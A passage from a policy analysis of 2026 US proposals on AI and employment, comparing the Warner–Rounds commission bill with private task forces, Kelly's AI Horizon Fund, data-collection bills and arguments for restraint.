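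SCSP, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness, runs the Task Force on AI and the Future of Work with the chip maker NVIDIA. The two organizations presumably fund it. On 10 March 2026, the day before the two senators introduced their bill, SCSP (2026) named them as co-chairs with Bajraktari and NVIDIA's co-founder Chris Malachowsky. The seven other members include Brynjolfsson, Gina Raimondo, the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb and a policy executive from OpenAI. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) appeared in May and warned that the country did not have "the luxury of waiting for certainty before we act".

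SCSP's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out on 2 December. It finds that AI has not caused mass unemployment, that early signs are mixed, and that how its effects will develop is unclear. It makes 19 recommendations. One would have the Labor Department lead a partnership that combines government and company data on AI and jobs. Three concern access to AI, and six concern education. The other nine, on helping workers adapt and spreading the gains, include paid residencies for people starting their careers, changes to unemployment insurance, special assistance for workers displaced by AI, and an "AI Prosperity Fund". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the report gives no amount for the fund and does not settle where its money would come from.

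These recommendations cover much of what S. 4046 would require in the commission's final report, with taxation the largest gap. They also deal with uncertainty differently from the bill, which would have the commission forecast employment 5 and 10 years ahead. The task force would instead have policymakers choose measurable thresholds in advance and expand support only if the labour market crossed them. For example, Congress could pass a law now that lengthened benefits automatically once unemployment among young graduates rose above a set rate. Policymakers would still have to choose the rate and agree on the response, but they would not have to predict when unemployment would reach it.

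The case for a commission is also weakened by the timetable of the task force, which the bill's own sponsors led. The task force urged the country to design or carry out its recommendations ideally within 12 to 24 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the commission met its deadlines, the commission's final report would arrive 16 months after the task force's, when two-thirds of the 24 months would have passed.

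The second private panel is the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026), which Raimondo and Paul Ryan lead. It started in June and named 20 more members in September, including Brynjolfsson again, a union president, the head of the Business Roundtable, the president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve and the labour economist Harry Holzer. S. 4046 does not guarantee a seat to a union or a labour economist, so the private panel may be better qualified on this subject. It has no sitting members of Congress. Its website invites donations from philanthropies, companies and individuals. Besides writing their playbooks, the members plan to hold listening sessions, visit employers and publish a final report in 2027.

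Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a very different body in December 2025. Its co-chairs are Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, along with Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, who serve because of their committee posts (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). All House Democrats may take part. Jeffries said he was acting because Republicans had "abandoned" the earlier bipartisan task force. The announcement mentions no budget. Goldstein found in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (2026) that the five leaders had received unusually large campaign support from AI executives, investors and political committees linked to the industry.

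That commission was to meet throughout 2026. In May, its co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area with researchers, labour experts and others, according to *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026), from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office. In June, it issued its statement against the Obernolte–Trahan draft. In September, Jeffries said the commission would "present an aggressive framework" on which Congress could act. He is now in line to become Speaker, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats planned many AI bills for the new year. Under the Senate text, Jeffries would appoint three members of the Warner–Rounds commission, but he would need its advice less if his own party's plan were ready first.

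The Federal Reserve also has an AI task force, and FedScoop's *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force* (2026) reports that Democrats want to add worker representatives to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed the bill, had already worked with the University of Notre Dame to publish options for helping workers in December 2025, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025). Congress has plenty of proposals, many of them from the same people. Brynjolfsson, for example, sits on both private panels and has endorsed another.

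### What the commission could add

Supporters could reply that none of these panels has subpoena power or seats legislators of both parties beside experts.

| | Sitting members of Congress | Other members | Subpoena power | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission in S. 4046 | 4 | 6 experts, 4 nonvoting officials | Yes, if both co-chairs sign | 13 months after enactment |
| SCSP–NVIDIA task force | 2, one from each party | 9 | No | December 2026 |
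| Raimondo–Ryan commission | None | 22 | No | 2027 |
| House Democrats' commission | 5 co-chairs, open to all House Democrats | None | No | Framework promised in September 2026 |

The claim about legislators is wrong as it stands, because the SCSP–NVIDIA task force included a Democratic and a Republican senator alongside outside experts. A narrower version is more defensible, because Warner and Rounds already agreed with each other when they joined the task force and spoke for nobody else. The commission would include House members, and all four party leaders would choose who sat on it. Agreement among its members would be better evidence of which proposals could pass Congress. The four departments would also have to respond in writing, which no private panel can require.

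The commission's subpoena power would set it apart from the other panels, but congressional committees already have that power. Democrats will control those committees from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee could then demand a company's internal plans for job cuts without a new law or a Republican co-chair's signature. It is less clear whether any committee will do so. Hendrix and Jackson sort the planned investigations under ten headings, from chips and data centres to surveillance, none of which is employment.

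If Warner is right that chief executives admit in private to job losses they play down in public, sworn testimony could be the commission's most valuable product. If published, it would give others evidence they could examine, in place of his account of an unnamed law firm. But the testimony would cover only one point in time. Warner's separate bill on reporting AI layoffs would produce figures continually, though it would not count people whom firms never hired.

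An official commission can still be useful after private panels have done their work. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to Raimondo at the Commerce Department, argues for a congressional commission on AI's catastrophic risks and cites a precedent from her time running the Markle Foundation. She writes that the foundation convened a task force on intelligence sharing in April 2002 and had a detailed plan within six months. Agencies began to adopt the plan, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its ideas, which then became law. Baird is describing her own foundation's success, and the attacks had put Congress under pressure to legislate that it does not yet face over AI and jobs. Still, the example suggests that the Warner–Rounds commission could start from the task force's 19 recommendations and spend its time finding out which of them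 both parties would vote for, and who would pay.

Baird would give her commission only six months to make its first report and would have the government take some safety measures at once. Raimondo takes a similar view on jobs. In September, before either of the private panels she belongs to had finished, she backed a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, to fund help for workers. In a statement his office published with the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), she called it "critical" that legislators "begin to act now".

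## The case for protecting workers now

Like Raimondo, unions, advocacy groups and several members of Congress want Congress to legislate before the studies are finished. They argue that enough is already known about AI at work to justify new laws, and that any delay harms workers. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who had earlier built internet platforms, says he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did".

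The delay would be longer than the commission's 13 months, because Congress would still have to pass a law and agencies would have to carry it out. S. 4046 will probably lapse in January. If the sponsors reintroduced it and the president signed the new version on 1 March 2027, the final report would be due in April 2028. A clerk who lost her job in June 2027 would have used up 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, the usual maximum in most states, by that December. Agencies also need time to prepare. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many state computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's wages.

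### The joint letter to Congress

The broadest statement of this view is a letter that 40 organisations sent to Congress in the spring of 2026, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. Two more organisations signed later. The signatories include the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and unions representing teachers, public employees, communications workers, service workers, shop workers and screenwriters. Civil rights and consumer groups also signed.

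The groups wrote that employers' use of AI could weaken workers' rights, lead to discrimination, invade privacy and disrupt working families' finances. Only the harm to family finances depends much on how many jobs AI eliminates. If a warehouse uses software to time every movement its packers make, or a company's screening program rejects older applicants, people suffer even if total employment never falls. The groups point out that employers have used such systems for years. Congress can therefore set limits on surveillance without waiting for a ten-year employment forecast. The commission might not address these problems anyway, because neither surveillance nor discrimination is among the 14 subjects that S. 4046 names.

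The signatories want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that every worker has some minimum protection and states can add more. They object to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which they say purports to stop states from protecting their own residents. They also complain that the Senate had not considered comprehensive legislation almost two years after senators published the 2024 AI roadmap. That delay is a reason to doubt that another report would lead to a law.

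The letter is less specific about what the minimum should contain. The groups praise bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour market data without naming any. They don't ask for notice of layoffs, a particular level of unemployment benefit or a new tax. They also don't mention the Warner–Rounds commission, though one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has endorsed it. The only commission they address is the one House Democrats set up, which they urge to listen to members who understand labour protections.

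### Notice, consultation and jobs

Members of Congress have made more specific proposals. Warner's own reporting bill would make employers disclose layoffs that result from AI. Some Republicans also support the idea. PYMNTS reports that a draft AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee uses text from a bill by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri to require public companies and federal agencies to report AI-related hiring and layoffs every quarter.

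A quarterly report would help Congress more than the people who lose their jobs, because it could reach the Labor Department after they had been dismissed. Advance notice would give workers time to look for another job or start a course while still on the payroll. The federal WARN Act already requires many larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, but it does not require them to say whether AI was the reason.

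Unions also want a say in how employers use AI. Jim McLaughlin, president of the Arizona food workers' union UFCW Local 99, says people "deserve a voice in what comes next". For example, a company could consult its call centre staff before it installs an AI system. The staff might know which calls the system would handle badly, and they could negotiate before the company cut any shifts. But consultation takes time, and Robb objects in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI* that the largest gains from AI will come from its use in ordinary companies, so anything that slows adoption there will delay or reduce the benefits.

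Some proposals go beyond notice and consultation. In August, three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and set up a Work Protection Administration, which would help create jobs to make up for AI layoffs (MLex, *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs*, 2026). Jacobs also leads the House bill for the commission. Warner has also gone ahead with other legislation, including a July bill to limit a tax break for data centres, according to the Tax Foundation. So two of the commission's four lead sponsors evidently think Congress can act before the commission reports.

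The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) goes further, calling for policies "to prevent job displacement due to AI". Preventing job losses, rather than helping people afterward, would probably require Congress to restrict how employers use AI.

### Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has the most developed alternative, an "AI Horizon Fund". He first proposed it in September 2025 as part of a plan called AI for America, and introduced it as legislation on 24 September 2026. The 2025 announcement, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, warned of up to 12 million "job transitions" by 2030. That figure reflects growing demand for labour in some fields as well as shrinking demand in others, so a transition is not necessarily a displacement.

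Kelly also said in a Senate speech that AI companies were getting rich from a technology trained on "the wealth of humanity's research, knowledge, and work", and should give some of the money back (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*). If he is right, the companies owe something even if AI destroys few jobs. He was also impatient, saying that "no one else is coming to the rescue."

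The largest technology companies would pay three new taxes, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The taxes would fall on digital advertising revenue, the use of AI (measured by the data it generates), and AI companies' "excess profits". Roll Call gives no rates, and Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes would raise each year when Roll Call asked.

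The tax on use is based on the amount of data, which is a poor guide to how much human work AI replaces. The bill taxes "computational processing" and defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out. Ten kilobytes holds roughly 1,700 words of English text. If the tax counted the size of a model's output, a 3,000-word contract summary that saved a paralegal a day's work would come to about two units, while a two-megabyte picture for a birthday card would come to about 200.

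The other two taxes are only loosely connected to displacement as well. A company with large advertising revenue would pay whether or not its AI had displaced any workers. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so the profits tax might raise little from them at first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and products. In the early years, much of the money would probably come from established companies, and a good deal of it from advertising. That may fit Kelly's fairness argument, but the taxes would not specifically target employers who replace their staff.

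Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. A council of AI experts would oversee it. Some members would come from labour, higher education and workforce development, whereas S. 4046 does not guarantee labour a place.

The most clearly defined promise is to people who lose their jobs. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks, so someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full period. If her state already paid $450 a week, the increase would cost $300 a week. At that rate, the initial $30 billion could pay for about 3.8 million people for 26 weeks, with nothing left for the fund's other purposes. Roll Call mentions no requirement that AI caused the job loss. Without one, claimants would not have to prove why their employers dismissed them, which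 they could seldom do, but the fund would also pay for layoffs unrelated to AI.

The fund would also pay for grants that help people move from paid service into "jobs that rely on human judgment, trust, physical presence" and similar qualities. These grants matter most for the graduates Warner worries about, whom unemployment insurance often doesn't cover. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks a major expansion of national service jobs could give such people their first work experience. The rest of the money would go to training, apprenticeships, small businesses and entrepreneurs. O'Sullivan also lists power and water infrastructure, though Roll Call describes energy as part of Kelly's wider plan.

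Union supporters of Kelly's bill include Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Sean O'Brien, who leads the Teamsters. Weingarten welcomes the tax on large technology companies and the place the bill gives to labour. O'Brien praises its "focus on the dignity of work", and an Arizona Teamsters local hopes the fund will support apprenticeships. Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, approves of the bill's help for new workers and people displaced in mid-career. Because she made her career in labour data, her support is a small sign that wanting better statistics is compatible with wanting early action.

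Polls show some public demand for this approach. Ramzanali cites one in which 69 per cent of working-class voters favoured taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to support workers, and another in which 64 per cent of voters in battleground states backed new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Working Families Power, which published the first, campaigns on behalf of workers, and its question was easy to agree with. In an August Gallup poll reported by Roll Call, only 27 per cent worried that technology could soon make their own jobs obsolete, though the worry was more common among younger workers.

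Kelly's bill had no cosponsors on the day after he introduced it. Like S. 4046, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law. A new version would face competition within Kelly's party. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee and in line to chair it, has his own bills to tax data centres and help displaced workers (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, October 2026). Democrats might be able to pass the taxes and spending by a simple majority in the Senate under special budget rules, but Trump could veto them. Kelly complains that the president sees no need for new guardrails on AI. The commission would not pay benefits to anyone, but it would be much easier to enact because it has Republican sponsors and would cost only $5.25 million.

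### Would the commission favour industry?

Some people who want early action suspect that a commission would do harm beyond causing delay. Five large technology companies are among the bill's 24 published endorsers, no union is, and no seat is reserved for workers. *Every Commission Studying AI Job Loss Is Funded by the Companies* (Kovac, 2026) calls this pattern "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the people who are supposed to oversee it. Kovac wrote the essay in the online publication Live in the Future two days after Warner and Rounds introduced the bill. She claims, without alleging bribery, that companies endorse only bodies that are unlikely to regulate them, so a commission with these endorsers would never recommend a levy on displacement or slower adoption. She expects it to recommend retraining instead, which shifts the burden of adjustment from employers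 to employees.

Parts of the essay are careless. Its title does not fit the commission, which would run on federal money, and endorsers would have neither a vote nor a right to a seat. Kovac's count of the endorsers also omits the two AI safety groups. Companies may have endorsed the commission for reasons other than expecting to control it, such as preferring one national inquiry to a collection of state laws or wanting to look cooperative.

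The task force that SCSP and NVIDIA ran partly tests Kovac's reasoning. In March she expected it to concentrate on training workers and complained that its launch announcement left out income replacement. Its final report went further, with proposals on unemployment insurance and an "AI Prosperity Fund". But the report left open who would pay for the fund, and Kovac had expected such a panel to avoid recommending a levy on AI companies. Industry opinion on taxes varies, however. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, supports Kelly's bill, and the Tax Foundation lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the advocates of AI taxes.

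The conflict-of-interest rule in S. 4046 offers some protection against industry influence, but the congressional leaders would decide how strictly to apply it. A strict reading could also exclude a union official whose members could gain from training grants. The leaders' freedom to choose is probably the better safeguard. From January, Democrats would select four of the six outside experts under the Senate text, and they could pick a labour economist or a union official with a national reputation in retraining. They could also pick four technology executives with the right expertise. The sponsors could remove much of the suspicion of industry influence by reserving a seat for a workers' representative and requiring the commission to publish any free services it accepts from companies.

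Kovac is openly hostile to the bill and suggests that the commission may be a "delay tactic", but she does not explicitly ask Congress to reject it. The joint letter and the union leaders' statements in support of Kelly do not mention the commission, so they are not evidence of opposition. Congress had not voted on the bill by June, so members who disliked it had no need to say so.

### Could early laws aim at the wrong problem?

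Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, object that the debate over new taxes has jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers have settled what they are trying to do. The possible aims can conflict. A tax that persuaded employers to keep their staff and use less AI would raise less money for the people who still lost their jobs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake*, a 2026 Bloomberg Tax editorial, accepts that many jobs will disappear entirely but rejects taxes meant to slow the process. That objection is weaker against Kelly's fund, whose main purpose is to pay for help.

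A different weakness of the fund is that it would depend partly on AI companies making high profits, which might not rise as workers are displaced. If competition made AI very cheap, employers could replace many workers while the developers earned little. Claims on the fund would then rise while one of its three taxes brought in almost nothing.

Benefits can also fail to help the workers they are meant for. If AI pushes bookkeepers into lower-paid office jobs without leaving them unemployed for long, a higher unemployment benefit would do little for them. Wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, would help much more. If firms mainly stop hiring graduates, neither would help much, and the service jobs would be the more useful part of Kelly's bill. The Tax Foundation similarly warns against tailoring tax policy to one economic outcome,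 because the possible outcomes vary so widely.

This reply is much weaker against limits on workplace surveillance, because the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast of job losses. It also doesn't rule out a stronger safety net. Robb thinks Kelly's plan relies too heavily on government, but he accepts that more extensive support could be appropriate if AI displaces jobs much faster than it creates them. He regards such support as a subject for "exploration and discussion", while Kelly wants the money in place before anyone knows whether that displacement will happen.

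## The case for better data and restraint

Two groups want Congress to move more slowly than Kelly wants. One wants the government to measure AI's effects properly before anyone recommends policy. The other expects the labour market to adjust mostly by itself and worries that early laws would slow useful AI adoption. Many people hold both views, but neither requires the other. For example, Hawley wants companies to report AI layoffs because he thinks AI is "already replacing American workers" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Hickenlooper, who complained in November that the Senate was too slow on AI, also sponsors a data bill.

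### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) in December 2025 with Hickenlooper and two other senators. The bill would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put better questions about AI into five federal surveys, three of employers and two of households (AGORA, *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*, 2025). The agencies would ask what kinds of AI people use, how often, and how it changes their tasks and skills.

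AI developers and employers could also voluntarily share anonymised data on AI use with the Labor Department. The government could use the data only for statistics, not to enforce regulations. Disclosure would be mandatory, however, if AI was "a substantial factor" in a mass layoff. The employer would have to say so in its WARN Act notice, describe the AI, give a good-faith estimate of its share of the job losses and list any retraining offered beforehand.

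The bill also takes a more cautious approach to forecasting than S. 4046. The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations and forecast employment in each two, four and eight years ahead. It would normally give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. A forecast might be, for example, that the country will have between 900,000 and 1.2 million bookkeepers in 2032. If the forecasters judge uncertainty well, the true figure should fall inside such ranges about 60 per cent of the time. Once the real figures came in, the department would have to publicly score each forecast against a simpler method, such as extending the existing trend. The Warner–Rounds commission would forecast every industry five and ten years ahead, and it would close long before anyone could check the results.

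The bill authorises $53.5 million in spending up to 2030, about ten times the commission's budget. But Congress would still have to provide the money in later spending laws, and the bill includes no extra money for the new survey questions. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* reported that three Democrats proposed a different bill on the day Banks introduced his. Their bill also calls for studies, but it would allow up to $90 million in grants in its first year for the workers most affected by AI.

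In July 2026, LegiScan's page for the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Like S. 4046, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

Hawley's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Warner cosponsored, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. They would report how many people they had laid off, begun to retrain or hired substantially because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for the same reason. The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end and decide which large private companies also had to report. Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, has a House bill of the same name.

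| Bill | Information | Source | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARE Act | How people and firms use AI | Five federal surveys | Agencies must ask, but the bill adds no duty to answer |
| PREPARE Act | Anonymised data on AI use | AI developers and employers | No |
| PREPARE Act | AI's part in a mass layoff | Employers that must give WARN Act notice | Yes |
| Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, empty posts and retraining due to AI | Listed companies, federal agencies, some private companies | Yes, every quarter |

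The count of empty posts would capture some of the lost hiring that layoff figures miss. If a publicly traded chain of dental practices did not replace a retiring receptionist because software now answered the telephone, it would have to report the post. But the bill covers only posts that someone held in the previous quarter, so a growing company that used AI instead of creating ten junior jobs would not have to report them.

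Each bill gives companies a reason to present a flattering picture. Hawley's bill sets no penalty for a false or missing report and promises confidentiality procedures only to privately held companies. A listed company that blamed AI for 500 layoffs could expect press coverage, and it could easily blame something else because it would judge the cause itself. Under the PREPARE Act's voluntary programme, companies would have less to fear from sharing data, but those that had kept their staff might be the most willing to join. The bill requires the Labor Department to look for this kind of bias and reduce it.

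### The July 2026 hearing

Banks chairs the HELP subcommittee on employment and workplace safety, and Hickenlooper is its senior Democrat. On 29 July they heard from five witnesses, listed in the Senate HELP Committee's *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026). Banks said existing statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing". The witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

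Ken Clark runs EmployIndy, the public workforce board for Indianapolis. In his written testimony, *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told*, Clark (2026) argued that AI would reshape far more jobs than it replaced. But he warned that companies that cut junior roles could later run out of experienced staff. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skill, similarly said that if AI takes over the demanding parts of a job, workers may no longer learn what they need to become supervisors.

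Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, wanted common definitions so that "we compare apples to apples". The Census Bureau's measure of AI use by businesses rose in November 2025 because the survey question changed. The bureau had been asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking about use in any business function. Reported use rose from 10 to 17 per cent, as Palagashvili (2026) told the subcommittee in *AI and the American Workforce*.

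Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made the most detailed requests. She wants the government to link businesses' survey answers about AI to records of their hiring, departures and pay, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. She would also add occupations to the wage records that employers file. These would then show, for example, whether a dental practice had lost receptionists and gained hygienists, which its industry code cannot show.

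Her third request was for timely figures on people who go into business alone. Between early 2024 and early 2026, applications to start businesses that seemed unlikely to hire anyone rose by 26.8 per cent in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, but fell by 0.4 per cent in construction and wholesale trade. Palagashvili does not claim that AI caused the difference. But a designer who leaves an agency to work for herself disappears from payroll data, so Congress could mistake her move for a job loss. Palagashvili also wants survey questions on which of workers' tasks AI has changed, and a joint annual report from the statistical agencies.

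The witnesses' support for better data is unsurprising. Both of the subcommittee's leaders sponsor the PREPARE Act, three of the five witnesses came from the leaders' home states, and Clark endorses the bill on the first page of the testimony. No witness represented a union. Still, the technical requests would help people who expect heavy job losses as much as people who do not.

### The case for restraint

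In November 2025, Will Rinehart of the conservative American Enterprise Institute gave Congress a fuller argument for holding back. He told the Joint Economic Committee in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (2025) that technologies with many uses spread slowly because firms have to reorganise around them. American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the change took another 20 years to complete. If AI spreads similarly slowly, workers and employers will have time to adapt.

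Rinehart also doubts that automation explains young people's trouble finding work. He suspects instead that AI has made hiring harder. Applicants can now apply for hundreds of jobs at once, and employers struggle to tell which of them are serious. New graduates usually lack the portfolio or former boss that experienced workers can point to. If he is right, a tax on AI companies would do nothing to fix the problem, but paid work experience might help a good deal.

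"Overreacting now may do more harm than good," he warned, referring to regulation, above all state AI laws. He wanted Congress to rely on existing law and limit what states could add. He was not discussing unemployment insurance or training, and Warner and Rounds introduced their bill four months later.

Rinehart's evidence that such laws slow adoption is thin. His main example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which legislators first expected the state to carry out within existing budgets. The state later put its own costs at $2.5 million to $5 million a year. This suggests that legislators can underestimate what such laws cost the state, but it doesn't show whether any business delayed using AI. Rinehart also estimated how many hours companies would spend complying with other states' bills, but he did so by asking language models to act as a compliance officer.

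The comparison with electricity is also open to question. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas an office can add some AI tools to the software it already has. Rinehart lists this among the issues policymakers should ask about. And if he is right that change will be slow, Congress has ample time for a 13-month commission.

By June 2026, Rinehart was asking Congress to prepare. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee to expect "uneven adjustment", with new barriers for some people starting their careers. He recommended better data and scenario planning, which means working out in advance what Congress would do in several plausible futures. In one, AI mostly helps workers; in another, it squeezes entry-level jobs while experienced staff become more productive. Scenario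 planning is close to the SCSP task force's proposal to set thresholds now and expand support if the labour market crosses them.

Palagashvili also expects adjustment, but she does not argue that early action would slow adoption. She wants Congress to make two changes now, neither of which depends on a forecast of job losses. The first would let benefits follow workers between employers and into self-employment, as ten states have begun to do. The second would treat a company's spending on training as generously as its spending on machines.

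The fear of slowing adoption therefore applies to some policies much more than others. A tax on computing would make AI more expensive to use, and a duty to consult staff could delay its adoption. A higher unemployment benefit would do neither, unless Congress paid for it with a tax on AI, as Kelly proposes.

### The Trump administration's position

Administration officials have mostly said that the labour market will cope. White House adviser Jacob Helberg called fears of huge job losses overhyped and expected new opportunities to emerge, as they had with computers, according to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025). In December 2025, David Sacks, who then ran AI policy at the White House, called the fear of widespread displacement a "hoax", according to Benzinga's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Debunks AI-Linked Job Losses* (2025).

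Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, has been more careful. He has accepted that AI may hold back some hiring but predicted that "the market will quickly find balance" (Bloomingbit, *Hassett "AI could cause a slowdown in the labor market"*). In May 2026 he said he saw "no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody their job", according to a TechRadar headline. The government also had a task force monitoring AI's effect on employment (Lee, *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs*, 2026). After a weak jobs report on 4 December, Hassett called the labour market "really, really hot" and did not mention AI in his explanation (Christopher, *Kevin Hassett Riffs On Disastrous Jobs Report 12-04-2026*, 2026).

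White House officials' private views may be less settled. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that officials were debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. Trump has suggested that Americans could eventually benefit financially from AI companies, according to IANS's *'Far better than expected'* (2026).

Some outside experts share the public optimism. In October, Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, reported their view that AI's effect on jobs had turned out far better than forecast. But if federal statistics cannot show how AI is changing work, as Banks says, then finding no sign of job losses in them is limited reassurance, which weakens Hassett's argument for calm. These gaps in the data don't support Warner's forecast of 30 per cent graduate unemployment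 either.

The administration has a practical reason to accept the PREPARE Act. The research hub it would create in the Labor Department would help carry out the White House's own AI Action Plan, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Gather Data About AI's Impact on Workforce*.

### The risks on both sides

Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning compared six bills on AI and jobs, including S. 4046, the PREPARE Act and the Job Impacts Clarity Act, in GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy. The bills date from the year to mid-March 2026, so the comparison leaves out Kelly's fund. Most of their provisions would improve data or expand training. Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training programmes could grow fast enough if job losses came quickly.

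They see a risk that Congress could overreact and waste money on a problem that never arrives. They also worry that it could prepare too little, leaving workers who lose their jobs with no support to train for or find new ones.

The size of each risk depends on the policy. If Congress pays colleges to retrain 100,000 bookkeepers and AI does not displace them, most of the money is wasted. If Congress raises unemployment benefits instead, the extra cost is much lower if the layoffs do not come, although people who lose their jobs for other reasons also receive more. GovAI therefore recommends better measurement, stronger unemployment insurance, and policies that Congress can adjust as the effects become clearer. Such policies also need good data, because a benefit that expands at a set threshold may expand at the wrong time if the figure that triggers it is inaccurate.

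### Working while the data arrive

The obvious objection to waiting for good data is that they take years to produce. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, accepts that the speed and scale of job losses are uncertain but sees that as "no excuse" for delaying help. The PREPARE Act's deadlines support the point about time. The calendar below assumes that Congress reintroduced both bills and the president signed them on 1 March 2027.

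| Date | Step | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | Interim report | Commission |
| 1 March 2028 | New survey questions due; AI statements in layoff notices begin | PREPARE Act |
| 1 April 2028 | Final report | Commission |
| 27 April 2028 | First forecasts for selected occupations | PREPARE Act |
| 1 September 2028 | First figures on moves between selected occupations | PREPARE Act |
| 1 March 2029 | Review of the voluntary data; study of aid for displaced workers | PREPARE Act |

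The commission would finish before most of the new data existed. Even the revised surveys would come too late to help much, because agencies have to ask a question several times before the answers show a trend. Hawley's bill would fit the commission's timetable better. If both bills passed on the same day and companies reported on time, the commission could have four quarters of company figures before its final report, although the first figures would probably be patchy.

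"Good policy starts with good data," Warner said of the Hawley bill, according to MeriTalk. S. 4046 would have the commission evaluate the government's data and research on AI, but much of the commission's other work would not need new statistics. For example, it could find out how quickly states can change their benefit systems, or how to decide who qualifies for help. The PREPARE Act assigns the second question to a study that could take two years.

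Supporters of restraint could accept a commission too, since it would impose nothing on employers, and neither Rinehart nor Palagashvili opposed one in their testimony. Supporters of restraint might object more to the requirement that the final report recommend legislation in all five areas, including taxation and unemployment insurance, because the commission could not just advise Congress to wait. It could recommend measures that take effect only if later figures justify them. But it would close in July 2028, before the first figures on moves between occupations were due, so Congress would have to ask someone else to monitor them.

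## Do commissions lead to laws, and soon enough?

Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989, and critics complain that decision-makers mostly ignore their recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Supporters of S. 4046 expect this commission to do better. The table compares it with four earlier commissions that dealt with similar subjects or served as a model for the bill.

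| Commission | Created to reported | Sitting members of Congress | Support for the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
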